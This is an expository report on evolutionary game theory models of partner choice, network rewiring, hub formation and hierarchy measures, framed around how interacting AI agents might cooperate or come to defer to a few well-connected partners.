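# Partner choice, cooperation and hierarchy among interacting AI agents

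## Games on changing networks and what counts as a hierarchy

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and acts along the way, for instance by sending messages, running code or buying things. Agents that share an environment often have reasons to deal with each other. One may sell data that another needs, or two may split a job that neither could finish alone. In some systems a developer decides in advance which agents deal with which, while in others the agents choose their own partners. Agents that choose might avoid cheats, so that honest dealing spreads. They might also crowd around the same few partners, or end up taking orders from them.

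Partner choice is any rule or learned policy by which an agent forms, keeps or cuts ties with others. Researchers have modelled it mathematically since about 2000, mostly with people and animals in mind. The models treat agents as points in a network and their interactions as ties between those points. In a coevolving network, the agents' ties and behaviour change in response to each other.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the spread of strategies

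Most of these models use one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents agree to swap files, and each can send either the real file (cooperate) or junk (defect). Each then earns the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects). Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines the game by that order and by a condition that many descriptions leave out, which is that the average of the highest and lowest payoffs (here 2.5) must be below the reward for mutual cooperation. Otherwise, two agents who met repeatedly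 could do at least as well by taking turns cheating each other.

When many agents are matched at random and a share $p$ of them cooperate, a cooperator earns $3p$ on average and a defector earns $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$. The defector earns $1 + p$ more, so it does better at every value of $p$.

Evolutionary game theory uses this gap in earnings to predict how the population will change. The theory began in biology and needs only a population, a few simple strategies, and a rule by which successful strategies spread. In the basic models, agents don't plan or calculate. Each has a strategy, such as "always defect", which becomes more common if it earns more than the average. This spread can represent offspring inheriting a trait or cultural change, in which agents pick up habits that seem to work.

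In the standard version, a strategy's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its earnings and divided by the population's average earnings. If 90% of agents start as cooperators and only earnings from the game count, the cooperators' share drops to 84% after one generation, 48% after four and below 1% after eight. The average payoff falls from 2.89 to almost 1.

Network models usually replace this population-wide formula with an imitation rule, in which agents copy the strategy of a more successful neighbour. The review *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) describes a strict form in which agents always copy their richest neighbour. In a looser form, a larger gap in earnings only makes copying more likely, so agents occasionally copy someone who is doing worse. Earnings are normally totalled over all of an agent's ties, which gives well-connected agents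 a large advantage. With the payoffs above, a cooperator with ten cooperating partners earns 30 per round, while a defector with four such partners earns 20. A neighbour of both who follows the strict rule will copy the cooperator, even though defecting earns more per partner.

### What changes when ties can change

Random matching is a strong assumption, and without it some cooperation can survive even if agents never change partners. On a fixed network, cooperators can form clusters where they mostly meet each other, a result that Perc and Szolnoki trace to simulations Nowak and May ran on a square grid in 1992. This protection weakens when agents have many ties. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) cites a rule for fixed networks in which game earnings only slightly affect who copies whom. Under this rule, a lone cooperator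 has a chance only if the benefit of its help, divided by the cost, exceeds the average number of ties. With 30 ties per agent, help that costs the giver 1 would have to be worth more than 30 to the receiver.

Rewiring, which means replacing a tie to one agent with a tie to another, gives cooperators a second defence because they can leave defectors. How much this helps depends on how quickly they leave. Suppose agents reconsider their strategies every ten rounds, and a defector whose partner has left can find only other defectors as partners. Two cooperators who stay together earn 30 each over the ten rounds. A defector whose partner never leaves earns 50. If the partner leaves after one round, the defector earns 5 and then 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 14 in total. If the partner leaves after five rounds, the defector earns 30, the same as a cooperator. If partners leave sooner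 than that, cooperators earn more than defectors, and other agents copy them.

The timescale ratio measures how fast ties change compared with how fast strategies change. Santos and colleagues write it as $W$, and in their simulation each update concerns a strategy with probability $1/(1+W)$ and a tie otherwise. At $W = 4$, there are on average four chances to change a tie for every chance to change a strategy. At $W = 0$, the network is fixed. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the other extreme, where agents rearrange their ties while the mix of strategies stays the same.

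In this simulation, with 1,000 agents, 30 ties each and help that gave the recipient twice what the helper gave up, cooperators replaced all defectors once $W$ passed about 4. Cooperators did far better than the fixed-network rule would suggest, but the threshold applies only to this model. Perc and Szolnoki describe another model in which cooperation does best at an intermediate ratio, and a third in which slow and fast rewiring work about equally well. They also warn against rules that build in the result, such as letting cooperators seek each other out without making defectors just as good at finding partners.

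*Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (Berner, Gross and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes coevolving networks from networks whose ties change on a preset schedule and from growth models in which only the number of existing ties matters. The best-known growth rule is preferential attachment, under which agents that already have many ties are more likely to gain new ones. This rule produces very well-connected agents even though the agents in the model don't do anything. Finding a few well-connected agents is therefore weak evidence that a system rewards good behaviour.

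A network that agents form is different from an organisation chart that a developer imposes. If a developer appoints one language model as manager and ten others as workers, the system has a hierarchy before any agent has chosen anything. If the hierarchy is still there a month later, this may only be because nobody has edited the code. A developer might also impose only part of the structure, such as a cap on the number of ties or a rule about which agents can see each other, and leave the rest to the agents. The test is whether the ties would have been different if the agents had behaved differently.

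### Three senses of hierarchy

Researchers use "hierarchy" to mean at least three things, and a network can have one of them without the others. The first is hub concentration, in which a few agents hold a large share of the ties. The second is directed order, in which copying, deference or information runs mostly one way between levels. The third is authority, in which some agents decide on behalf of others.

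Hub concentration is the easiest to measure. An agent's degree is the number of ties it has, and a hub is an agent with far more ties than most. *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, by Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, presents one of the first models in which a hierarchy emerged, and measures hub concentration by dividing the variance of degree by the mean degree. In a star of five agents, one agent is in the centre and the other four are connected only to it, so the degrees are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the mean is 1.6. The mean of the squared degrees is 4, so the variance is $4 - 1.6^2 = 1.44$ and the measure is $1.44/1.6 = 0.9$. In a ring, every agent has two ties, so the variance and the measure are both zero.

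A large network with randomly placed ties has a value of about 1, slightly above that of the five-agent star, even though every tie in the star involves the centre and the random network has no real hubs. The star's value is low because the star is small; a star of 100 agents would have a value of 48. *Normalised degree variance* (Smith and Escudero, 2018) rejects the simple ratio for comparing networks of different sizes and proposes a version that always lies between 0 and 1. This version gives the five-agent star 0.6 and the 100-agent star 0.98. The simple ratio still works for following one network over time, as long as the numbers of agents and ties stay roughly constant.

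The measure of directed order comes from ecology, where a species' trophic level is its height in the food web. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, adapted the idea so that it works for any network whose ties have a direction. Give each agent $i$ a level $h_i$, and try to make every tie climb exactly one level. Usually no set of levels manages this, so choose the levels that make the misses as small as possible overall. Trophic incoherence, $F$, is the average squared miss that remains:

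$$F = \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,(h_j - h_i - 1)^2}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the tie from agent $i$ to agent $j$. $F$ lies between 0 and 1, and low values mean strong order.

If the four outer agents of the star all point to the centre, placing them at level 0 and the centre at level 1 makes every tie climb one level, so $F = 0$. Now suppose three agents form a cycle, with A pointing to B, B to C, and C back to A. Following the arrows all the way round leads back to the starting level, so the three climbs must add up to zero. The best choice is to put all three agents on the same level. Each tie then climbs zero levels instead of one, and $F = 1$. *Strong Connectivity in Real Directed Networks* (2022) gives directed cycles as its example of a network with no hierarchy.

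Most networks fall between these extremes. Suppose A points to B, B points to C, and A also points straight to C. Each tie should span one level, but the direct tie from A to C covers the same distance as the other two combined. The best levels are $-2/3$, $0$ and $2/3$, so every tie is off by a third of a level and $F = 1/9$. MacKay and colleagues found $F$ to be 0.08 for the food web of a Scottish estuary and 0.63 for the trade between industries in the United States.

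$F$ has a blind spot: it stays the same if every arrow is reversed. It shows how strongly the ties line up but not which end is the top, and that depends on whether an arrow stands for "copies" or "informs". Ties that run equally strongly in both directions cancel out, and a network made up only of such ties always has $F = 1$. The two measures can therefore disagree completely, as four small networks show (degree here counts an agent's partners, whichever way the arrows point):

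| Network of five agents | Degree variance ÷ mean | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Star, outer agents point to the centre | 0.9 | 0 |
| Star, every tie runs both ways | 0.9 | 1 |
| Chain, each agent points to the next | 0.15 | 0 |
| Ring, each agent points to the next | 0 | 1 |

Neither number measures authority. An agent whom everyone asks for advice could be at the centre of the first star and still be unable to make anybody do anything. Identifying authority requires looking at who assigns the work or divides the rewards, and at what happens to an agent that refuses. Mao and Tino (2026) distinguish hierarchy from authority in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, where they track a simulated population with $F$. They define hierarchy as the direction in which information flows, and describe the agent that leads a group in their model as a temporary point of coordination.

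### Three tests of stability

"Stable" is just as ambiguous. In the weakest sense, it means that the network keeps its shape, which can be checked by computing either measure repeatedly and seeing whether it settles. In a stricter sense, it means that the same agents stay on top. If the five-agent star gets a new centre every week, its hub concentration is 0.9 every week, but it is stable only in the weakest sense.

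Santos and colleagues cite long-running observations of human social networks whose overall properties stayed fairly steady while individuals kept changing their ties. In Mao and Tino's model, agents age and die, so a hierarchy that lasts for thousands of time steps has to outlive the agents that were first at the top. If twenty runs of a simulation all end in a hierarchy, the model produces hierarchies reliably, but the leaders in any one run might still be changing.

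The third test is whether the structure survives a shock, such as the loss of an agent or a sudden change in its behaviour. The result depends heavily on which agent is affected. Removing an outer agent from the five-agent star leaves a four-agent star, but removing the centre leaves the other four with no ties. A hierarchy can therefore look settled for a long time only because nothing has happened to its hub. When Zimmermann and colleagues forced the best-connected agent in a settled, cooperative network to defect, defection cascaded through the population and the whole network reorganised. After such a shock, it helps to check both the measure and which agents are on top, since a network can rebuild the same pattern around different ones.

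## Imitating agents whose defectors replace partners: how leaders emerge and fall

In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2004 model, only defectors can look for new partners, so a cooperator cannot leave a defector that exploits it. Cooperation still usually takes over in large populations, and it comes to depend on a few well-connected cooperators.

### One round of the game

The payoffs are simpler than in the file-swapping example. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns $b$, the temptation, which is between 1 and 2. All other payoffs are zero, so a cooperator facing a defector earns the same as a defector facing a defector. Strictly speaking, this puts the game on the border of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Zimmermann and colleagues noticed no difference when they let mutual defection pay up to 0.1.

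Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent plays all its neighbours, making the same move against each, and adds up its earnings.
2. Every agent copies the strategy of its richest neighbour. An agent that is richer than all its neighbours is "satisfied" and keeps its own strategy.
3. A defector that has just copied another defector replaces its tie to that agent, with probability $p$, by a tie to an agent picked at random.

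The agent at the other end of the new tie can't refuse it, and the total number of ties never changes. Step 3 is based on the idea that two defectors earn nothing from each other, so both gain by looking elsewhere. In a mixed pair, the cooperator would like to leave and the defector would like to stay. The model assumes these wishes cancel out, so it keeps the tie. Models in which ties depend on both partners' strategies drop this restriction.

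*Cooperation and the Emergence of Role Differentiation* (Eguíluz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the steps with six agents and a temptation of 1.3. Agent F is the only defector and earns 2.6 from its two neighbours, A and B, who earn 1 and 2. A is also tied to C, a cooperator who earns 3, so A copies C and keeps cooperating. B's richest neighbour is F, so B copies F and becomes a defector. B then drops F and by chance gets A as its new partner. B now has three cooperating partners and will earn 3.9 in the next round, more than anyone else, so the immediate effect of the rule is to help defectors.

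### Cooperation survives high temptation

Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents linked at random, with an average of eight ties each. They ran the model from 100 different starting conditions, with 60% of the agents cooperating at the start. When ties were fixed ($p = 0$), cooperation fell as the temptation $b$ rose, and almost vanished as $b$ approached 2. When defectors could rewire, more than 80% of agents cooperated at every value of $b$, and eventually no agent changed its strategy or its partners.

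Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*, give figures for a close variant, in which an unsatisfied defector can drop any of its defecting neighbours and mutual defection pays 0.1. The last three columns are for $p = 1$:

| Temptation | Cooperators, fixed ties | Cooperators, rewiring | Ties of best-connected cooperator | Ties of best-connected defector |
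|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 90% | 99% | 26 | 11 |
| 1.35 | 58% | 99% | 41 | 12 |
| 1.55 | 38% | 99% | 54 | 12 |
| 1.75 | 3% | 98% | 57 | 13 |
| 1.95 | 1% | 96% | 72 | 14 |

The averages in the 2004 paper leave out the runs in which everyone ended up defecting. Those runs can't recover, because no cooperators are left to copy, and the defectors keep swapping partners forever. How often this happens depends heavily on population size. At a temptation of 1.6 and $p = 0.01$, Eguíluz and colleagues found that 6% of runs with 10,000 agents ended in universal defection, against 80% of runs with 1,000, so average cooperation across all the 1,000-agent runs could be at most 20%. Starting with fewer cooperators also makes universal defection more likely. The cooperation figure of 80% or more therefore applies only to runs in which cooperation survived.

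The value of $p$ mainly affects how quickly the network settles. This takes about 1,000 steps at $p = 0.01$ and about ten at $p = 1$, where ties change as fast as strategies.

### How a cooperator becomes a leader

Letting defectors replace partners helps cooperators because being copied lowers a defector's earnings and raises a cooperator's. A defector earns $b$ from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from a defecting one, so it loses $b$ when a cooperating neighbour copies it, and that neighbour may then leave as well. A cooperator earns 1 more for every defecting neighbour that copies it.

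Searching defectors widen this gap. When one links to a cooperator who is richer than the defector and all the defector's other neighbours, it copies the cooperator and keeps the tie. The cooperator gains a partner and becomes a little richer, which makes it more likely to convert the next defector that links to it. Eguíluz and colleagues call the cooperators at the end of this process leaders, though they add that these agents neither seek the position nor try to keep it. In this report's terms, a leader here is a hub that others copy, and it has no authority over them. Its position does not come from a head start, since the same roles appeared when Eguíluz and colleagues gave all agents the same number of ties at the beginning.

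The hubs are modest in size. At a temptation of 1.75, the best-connected cooperator in the table has about seven times the average number of ties, but only 0.14% of all the ties in the network. As the temptation rises, the tail of the degree distribution approaches an exponential, in which the number of agents falls by a constant factor with each additional tie. Zimmermann and colleagues found no power law, the much slower decline that produces a few enormous hubs. They also found that the variance of degree divided by the mean, which is 1 for their random starting network, rose clearly above 1 only when $p$ was large. Yet cooperation was above 80% even at $p = 0.01$, so cooperation in this model does not depend on strong hub concentration.

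Cooperation doesn't require tight groups of cooperators either. On a fixed grid, cooperators survive by clustering, but here an agent's partners are hardly more likely to be linked to each other than in a random network. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew just 1% of new partners from among the partners of an agent's current partners, this likelihood rose a hundredfold, but most of the other results stayed the same.

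### The imitation network and the condition for rest

To see what holds a settled network together, Zimmermann and colleagues drew an arrow from each unsatisfied agent to the neighbour it copies, and called the result the imitation network. In a settled state, this network consists of trees of cooperators. Each cooperator copies a richer neighbour, except the leader at the top, who copies nobody. In one simulation at a temptation of 1.75, a single leader's tree included about half of the 10,000 agents. A leader with a few dozen direct ties can therefore have thousands of agents copying it, directly or through others.

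This is directed order, and it is perfect by the measure introduced earlier. Each agent copies at most one other, and only a richer one, so there can be no cycles and every arrow can go up exactly one level, which gives $F = 0$. Copying also gives $F = 0$ on a fixed network and in the middle of a collapse. The perfect score follows from the rule "copy the richest" and doesn't show whether a lasting hierarchy has emerged. Rewiring makes the arrows stop changing.

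For that to happen, two conditions must hold. No two defectors can have a tie to each other, and whenever a defector exploits a cooperator, the three earnings must line up as follows:

$$\text{cooperator's model} > \text{defector} > \text{exploited cooperator}$$

An exploited cooperator's model is the richer cooperator it copies. Suppose the temptation is 1.7, so a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 5.1. One of these neighbours has four cooperating partners and earns 4, and its model has six and earns 6. The neighbour earns less than the defector, but its model earns more than either, so the neighbour keeps cooperating and nothing changes.

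Now suppose one of the model's partners starts defecting. The model then earns 5, less than the defector's 5.1, so the exploited cooperator copies the defector instead. If nothing else has changed, this new defector earns 6.8 in the next round from its four cooperating partners, one of whom is the model. The model has now lost a second cooperating partner and earns only 4. Unless it can copy a cooperator that earns even more than the new defector, it defects too, and the agents below it in the tree lose their reason to cooperate. Zimmermann and colleagues call such a chain of copying an avalanche.

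The condition for rest also means that the richest agent in a settled network must be a cooperator, since every defector has a richer cooperator two steps away. On average, though, defectors earn more than cooperators. Most cooperators are what Eguíluz and colleagues call conformists, who copy a richer cooperator and stay fairly poor themselves. The few remaining defectors, called exploiters, each have many cooperating partners. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of economic inequality, can be twice as high in the settled network as in a random one. Cooperation survives here because agents compare themselves with their richest neighbour. If they compared the average earnings of the two strategies, they would conclude that defecting earns more.

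### Shocks and noise

Avalanches also occur while the network is still settling. A defector searching for a new partner may link to a leader with a lower payoff than its own, and the leader then copies it. In the simulation that Zimmermann and colleagues used for their shock test, with a temptation of 1.7 and $p = 1$, cooperation rose and crashed several times in about 80 steps before it stabilized. Two hundred steps later they forced the leader to defect, and the swings began again.

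Recovery depends on the few rich cooperators who survive the crash. Most ties now join two defectors, and the degrees look random again. As the defectors search for new partners, some find these cooperators and copy them, and new trees form. In the earlier variant, a new leader with fewer ties took over after a cascade if any cooperators were left. Forcing an ordinary agent to switch usually caused only a brief disturbance.

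A settled network is therefore stable in the first two senses, since it keeps its shape and the same agents stay on top. It fails the third test because, after a shock to a leader, cooperation generally returns but agents may not regain their old positions. The test also involves switching only one agent, whereas AI agents that share one underlying model might all switch together.

The pattern survives repeated shocks better when they are less frequent. When Zimmermann and colleagues made randomly chosen agents switch strategy in the variant, cooperation held up across nearly the whole range of temptations if the switches were rare, because the network had time to recover before the next leader fell. More frequent switches made a collapse into full defection more likely. In the 2004 paper, continuous noise likewise weakened cooperation by setting off avalanches. Zimmermann and Eguiluz (2005),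 in *Cooperation, social networks, and the emergence of leadership in a prisoner's dilemma*, describe swings between almost total defection and full cooperation. Eguíluz and colleagues suggest that these crises might be smaller if cooperators, too, could leave defectors.

### When the payoffs change too

In the simulations above the temptation never changes, however many agents cooperate. Lee, Holme and Wu (2010), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structures in Multiadaptive Games*, let it vary, on the assumption that cheating pays better in a prosperous society. If $\rho$ is the share of cooperators, the temptation changes in each step by

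$$b(t+1) = b(t) + 4\,(\rho - 0.5)$$

With 60% cooperators it rises by 0.4, and with 40% it falls by 0.4. The 10,000 agents sit on a grid. Most have four permanent neighbours, and each also has one free tie. An agent that is poorer than its richest neighbour usually copies that neighbour's strategy and, at the same time, moves its own free tie to the agent that the neighbour's free tie connects to. Cooperators and defectors follow the same rule, so both can choose partners.

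The outcome depends on the initial temptation to defect. When it is no higher than about 2, the share of cooperators swings and settles at one half. At very high values, everyone ends up defecting. In between, a run can end in full cooperation, an even split or full defection, and at some values full cooperation is almost certain.

The even split most clearly supports the idea that hubs protect cooperation, because every agent with 77 or more free ties cooperates even though half of all agents defect. Full cooperation produces even larger hubs, and this time their numbers follow a power law over a wide range. But when everyone cooperates, an agent's earnings depend only on how many ties it has, so free ties move roughly by preferential attachment and hubs behave like everyone else. When everyone defects, all agents earn nothing and the free ties are distributed at random.

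The takeover by cooperators is also less impressive than it sounds. In Lee and colleagues' example, which starts with a temptation of 3.5, defection spreads first and drives the temptation below 1. Exploiting a cooperator then yields less than cooperating with one, so the dilemma temporarily disappears. A cooperating hub forms during this period, and by the time the temptation climbs back, too few defectors remain. After the last one has gone, the temptation keeps rising by 2 at every step, but no agent is left to act on it. Lee and colleagues note that full cooperation would not be stable if new defectors could appear by mutation. Full cooperation also almost never arose when agents updated their ties 100 times as often as their strategies.

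### Do hubs sustain cooperation?

In both models hubs and cooperation grow together, so it is hard to tell whether hubs cause cooperation. Simulations on fixed networks can test this. Perc and Szolnoki credit Santos and Pacheco (2005) with the main result, that in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two related games, cooperation does well on scale-free networks, where degrees follow a power law. They attribute this mostly to how unequal the degrees are. Santos and Pacheco used the looser imitation rule, so the result doesn't depend on always copying the richest.

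The reason is again that being copied lowers a defecting hub's earnings and raises a cooperating hub's. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, 15 of whom cooperate, and the temptation is 1.7. If the hub defects, it earns 25.5 at first, but only 8.5 once ten of the cooperators have copied it. If it cooperates, it earns 15 at first, and 20 once its five defecting neighbours have copied it.

All this assumes that ties are free. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* finds that unequal networks help cooperation when the participation cost is low, but lose that advantage when it is high. If each tie in the example took 0.8 off an agent's payoff per round, the cooperating hub with 15 cooperating neighbours would lose 1, while an agent with just two partners, both cooperating, would earn 0.4, so nobody would have a reason to copy the hub. Even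 when ties are free, more inequality isn't always better. *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) reports the best results for networks between the extremes. And according to Santos and colleagues, when agents have many ties each, unequal degrees can't sustain cooperation unless the agents can also rewire.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran the most direct test, using people, in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where players had between two and 16. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units, defecting against a cooperator paid 10 and everything else paid nothing, a temptation of about 1.43. As in the simulations,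 players made the same move against all their neighbours. They kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, and in a 59-round control they got new ones every round.

Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks, starting at around 60%, dropping quickly to about 40% and then sliding to about 30%. If hubs sustained cooperation among people, the unequal network should have done better. Well-connected players did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

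The students' choices suggest why. They could see their neighbours' earnings, but this did not affect what they did next. Many followed a pattern that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had also cooperated. After defecting, they paid little attention to their neighbours' cooperation or even exploited it. Others cooperated or defected almost regardless of what their neighbours did. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), by four members of the team, had predicted the outcome. Its simulation replaced imitation with behaviour recorded in earlier experiments, and that change alone made the level of cooperation the same on very different networks. The simulation did not predict the slow decline, which the team suspects came from conditional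 cooperators gradually giving up.

Smaller experiments point the same way. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 players, some on fixed grids and some with neighbours that changed after every round. They concluded that the way players updated their strategies does not promote cooperation.

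Defenders of the hub theory can reasonably object that the experiment hid the hubs' main advantage. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed their players average earnings per neighbour, so a hub with 16 partners looked no richer than a player with two who did equally well against each. In the simulations, hubs are worth copying because their earnings are totals. Still, the students ignored even the differences they could see, and it would take another experiment to show that they would have copied a visibly rich hub.

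The result is more relevant to who copies whom than to partner choice, because no student could pick or drop a neighbour. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that imposing a network on people may be wasted effort, but they expect very different results when players form the network themselves. They cite experiments with groups of up to 20 people that strongly suggest this.

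## Agents that form and cut ties by strategy: cooperation through fast partner change

In Zimmermann and colleagues' model, only defectors could leave their partners, and they could leave only other defectors. If cooperators can leave too, cooperation depends on how long ties between cooperators last compared with ties to defectors, and no longer on having a rich leader to copy. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) turned this idea into a short calculation in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*.

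### How often each pair is linked

Pacheco and colleagues call their model active linking. An agent's willingness to form ties, $\alpha$, can depend on its strategy. Two unlinked agents with strategies $i$ and $j$ form a tie at rate $\alpha_i\alpha_j$, so ties form slowly if either agent is reluctant. An existing tie breaks at rate $\gamma_{ij}$, which depends on both strategies. For example, if cooperators are quick to drop defectors, $\gamma_{ij}$ is high for ties between the two.

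Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of pairs with strategies $i$ and $j$, and $X_{ij}$ the number of those pairs that currently have a tie. Then

$$\frac{dX_{ij}}{dt} = \alpha_i\alpha_j\,(N_{ij} - X_{ij}) - \gamma_{ij}X_{ij}$$

The first term counts new ties and the second counts broken ones. When the two balance, the share of these pairs that have a tie is

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_i\alpha_j}{\alpha_i\alpha_j + \gamma_{ij}}$$

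This is also the share of time that any such pair is linked. Suppose every agent has a willingness of 0.3, so unlinked pairs form ties at a rate of 0.09 per round. Ties between two cooperators break at a rate of 0.01 and last 100 rounds on average, while all other ties break at a rate of 0.21 and last about five. Two cooperators are then linked $0.09/0.10 = 90\%$ of the time, and any other pair $0.09/0.30 = 30\%$.

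### How the dilemma becomes a coordination game

A pair that is linked 30% of the time collects 30% of the payoffs it would earn if it were always linked. Multiplying each payoff by the share of time linked gives the effective game. With the file-swapping payoffs, it looks like this:

| Agent's move | Partner's move | Payoff | Share of time linked | Effective payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
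| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |

Strategies now spread as if every agent always played every other agent for the effective payoffs. These payoffs turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game, in which the best move is the one that most others are making. An agent among cooperators gets more by cooperating (2.7 rather than 1.5), while an agent among defectors still gets more by defecting (0.3 rather than 0).

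If a share $p$ of agents cooperate, a cooperator earns $2.7p$ per potential partner and a defector earns $1.5p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 1.2p$. These payoffs are equal at $p = 0.2$. Above 20%, cooperators earn more and their strategy spreads until everyone cooperates. Below 20%, defectors take over, although in a small population chance can sometimes push the share of cooperators above 20%.

A defector still gets 5 instead of 3 from any cooperator it is linked to, but it does worse overall because it spends most of its time without cooperating partners. Cooperation can hold only if cooperators are linked to each other more than $5/3$ times as often as they are linked to defectors. In this example, that means a cooperator and a defector must be linked less than 54% of the time.

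The 20% threshold also depends on how long defectors stay with each other. It would rise to 43% if two defectors were linked 90% of the time, as two cooperators are, and fall to zero if they separated immediately. Defectors who leave each other therefore help cooperators, as in the imitation model, but the reason here is simpler: they give up the small income they could have had from each other.

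Full cooperation is fairly robust in this game. A single defector among cooperators earns less than they do, so its strategy doesn't spread, and cooperation would collapse only if a shock pushed it below 20%. In the imitation model, one defecting hub could set off an avalanche of defection. Full defection is just as self-sustaining in this game as full cooperation, so a few cooperators in a population of defectors will usually die out.

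The same rescaling applies to other games. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and either can clear it alone or both can share the work. Cooperators and defectors normally coexist in this game. When links change quickly, cooperating can become the better choice whatever others do. For this to happen, cooperators need only half the linking advantage they would need in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same costs and benefits.

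### Why ties have to change faster than strategies

The effective payoffs are long-run averages, and agents will act on them only if they wait long enough before comparing earnings. Suppose an agent has 100 potential partners, half of whom cooperate, and all agents start out linked to each other. In the first round a defector earns 300 and a cooperator earns 150. As ties to defectors break, a defector's earnings per round fall towards 90 and a cooperator's towards 135. With the rates above, cooperators start earning more per round after four or five rounds, but their total earnings catch up only after about 13 rounds. Agents that compare totals before then will copy the defectors.

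When ties change slowly, a cooperator can also gain by switching to defection. Once the network has settled, a cooperator in this example has ties to about 45 cooperators and 15 defectors and earns 135 per round. If it starts defecting, it earns 240 in the next round because it still has those ties. Its income drops towards 90 only as its partners leave. If ties never change, agents play the original game on the network they started with.

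Pacheco and colleagues checked their calculation in simulations with 100 agents, all linked to each other at the start and half of them cooperating. Helping took 0.5 from the helper's payoff and added 1 to the partner's, which put the threshold at a little over a third. As the theory predicts for the two extremes, cooperation won when ties changed quickly and lost when they changed slowly. The formula also worked over a wider range of timescale ratios than they had expected. The switch from one outcome to the other took place within a factor of ten, at a point where ties were changing 10 to 100 times more slowly than strategies according to the text, but 10 to 100 times faster according to a caption. The text's version fits better with their surprise at how widely the formula worked.

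### Where the breaking rates come from

In the example, cooperators win because mixed ties break 21 times as fast as ties between cooperators, and that number is arbitrary. This is close to the problem Perc and Szolnoki warn about, in which a rule for choosing partners builds in the result. Pacheco and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which a tie's lifetime is proportional to the average profit of its two partners.

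If an agent gives up $c$ to help a partner who gains $b$, two cooperators each gain $b - c$ from their tie. In a mixed pair, the defector gains $b$ and the cooperator loses $c$, so their average gain is half that of two cooperators. Their tie also lasts half as long. Two defectors gain nothing and separate immediately. Under these assumptions, cooperation can hold only if $b$ is more than twice $c$. The requirement gets stricter as agents become more eager to form ties, because a defector that loses a partner soon finds another.

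This version does not sustain cooperation with the file-swapping payoffs. The defector's gains from cheating count towards keeping a tie, and a mixed pair averages 2.5 per agent, against 3 for two cooperators. Mixed ties therefore last almost as long as cooperative ones, and cooperators are linked to each other at most 1.2 times as often as to defectors, well below the $5/3$ they need. Cooperation in this game needs a rule that gives more weight to the exploited partner, for instance by letting either agent end the tie on its own.

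In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) let the speed of leaving evolve by making the willingness to cut bad ties part of what agents pass on. Competition between cooperators and defectors led to an arms race in how quickly agents adjusted their ties, so fast partner change emerged without anyone imposing it. Staying loyal to a bad partner hurt both the agent and the group. The defectors' constant search for new victims also made the network more unequal, which helped cooperators survive.

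### Rewiring when agents know only their neighbours

Santos and colleagues use no fixed breaking rates. In their simulation, an agent's earnings affect whether it can leave. Any agent, whatever its own strategy, is satisfied with a tie to a cooperator and dissatisfied with a tie to a defector. When a tie comes up for review, one of three things happens:

- Two cooperators keep their tie.
- In a mixed pair, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The cooperator may or may not get its way, depending on what each earns.
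- Two defectors always give up their tie, and one of them gets to redirect it.

The probability that agent A prevails over agent B is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\Pi_A - \Pi_B)}}$$

where $\Pi$ is an agent's total earnings and $\beta$ determines how much earnings matter. Suppose help costs 1 and is worth 2. A cooperator with 15 cooperating and 15 defecting partners earns nothing overall, while a defector with 15 cooperating partners earns 30. In most of the simulations $\beta$ was 0.005, which gives the cooperator a 46% chance of leaving this defector. Even a badly exploited cooperator therefore gets away almost half the time, and quickly gets another chance if ties come up for review often.

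An agent that leaves a partner doesn't know who would make a good replacement, so it moves the tie to a random neighbour of that partner. This is a reasonable guess because defectors try to surround themselves with cooperators. Defectors search the same way, so the rule gives cooperators no better information about partners than defectors have.

The critical timescale ratio was about 4 with 30 ties per agent. Santos and colleagues varied the number of ties from 10 to 40 and found that the ratio rose with it, since an agent with more ties has more bad ones to replace. The ratio fell when earnings mattered less, because poorer agents were then less likely to abandon cooperation before finding better partners.

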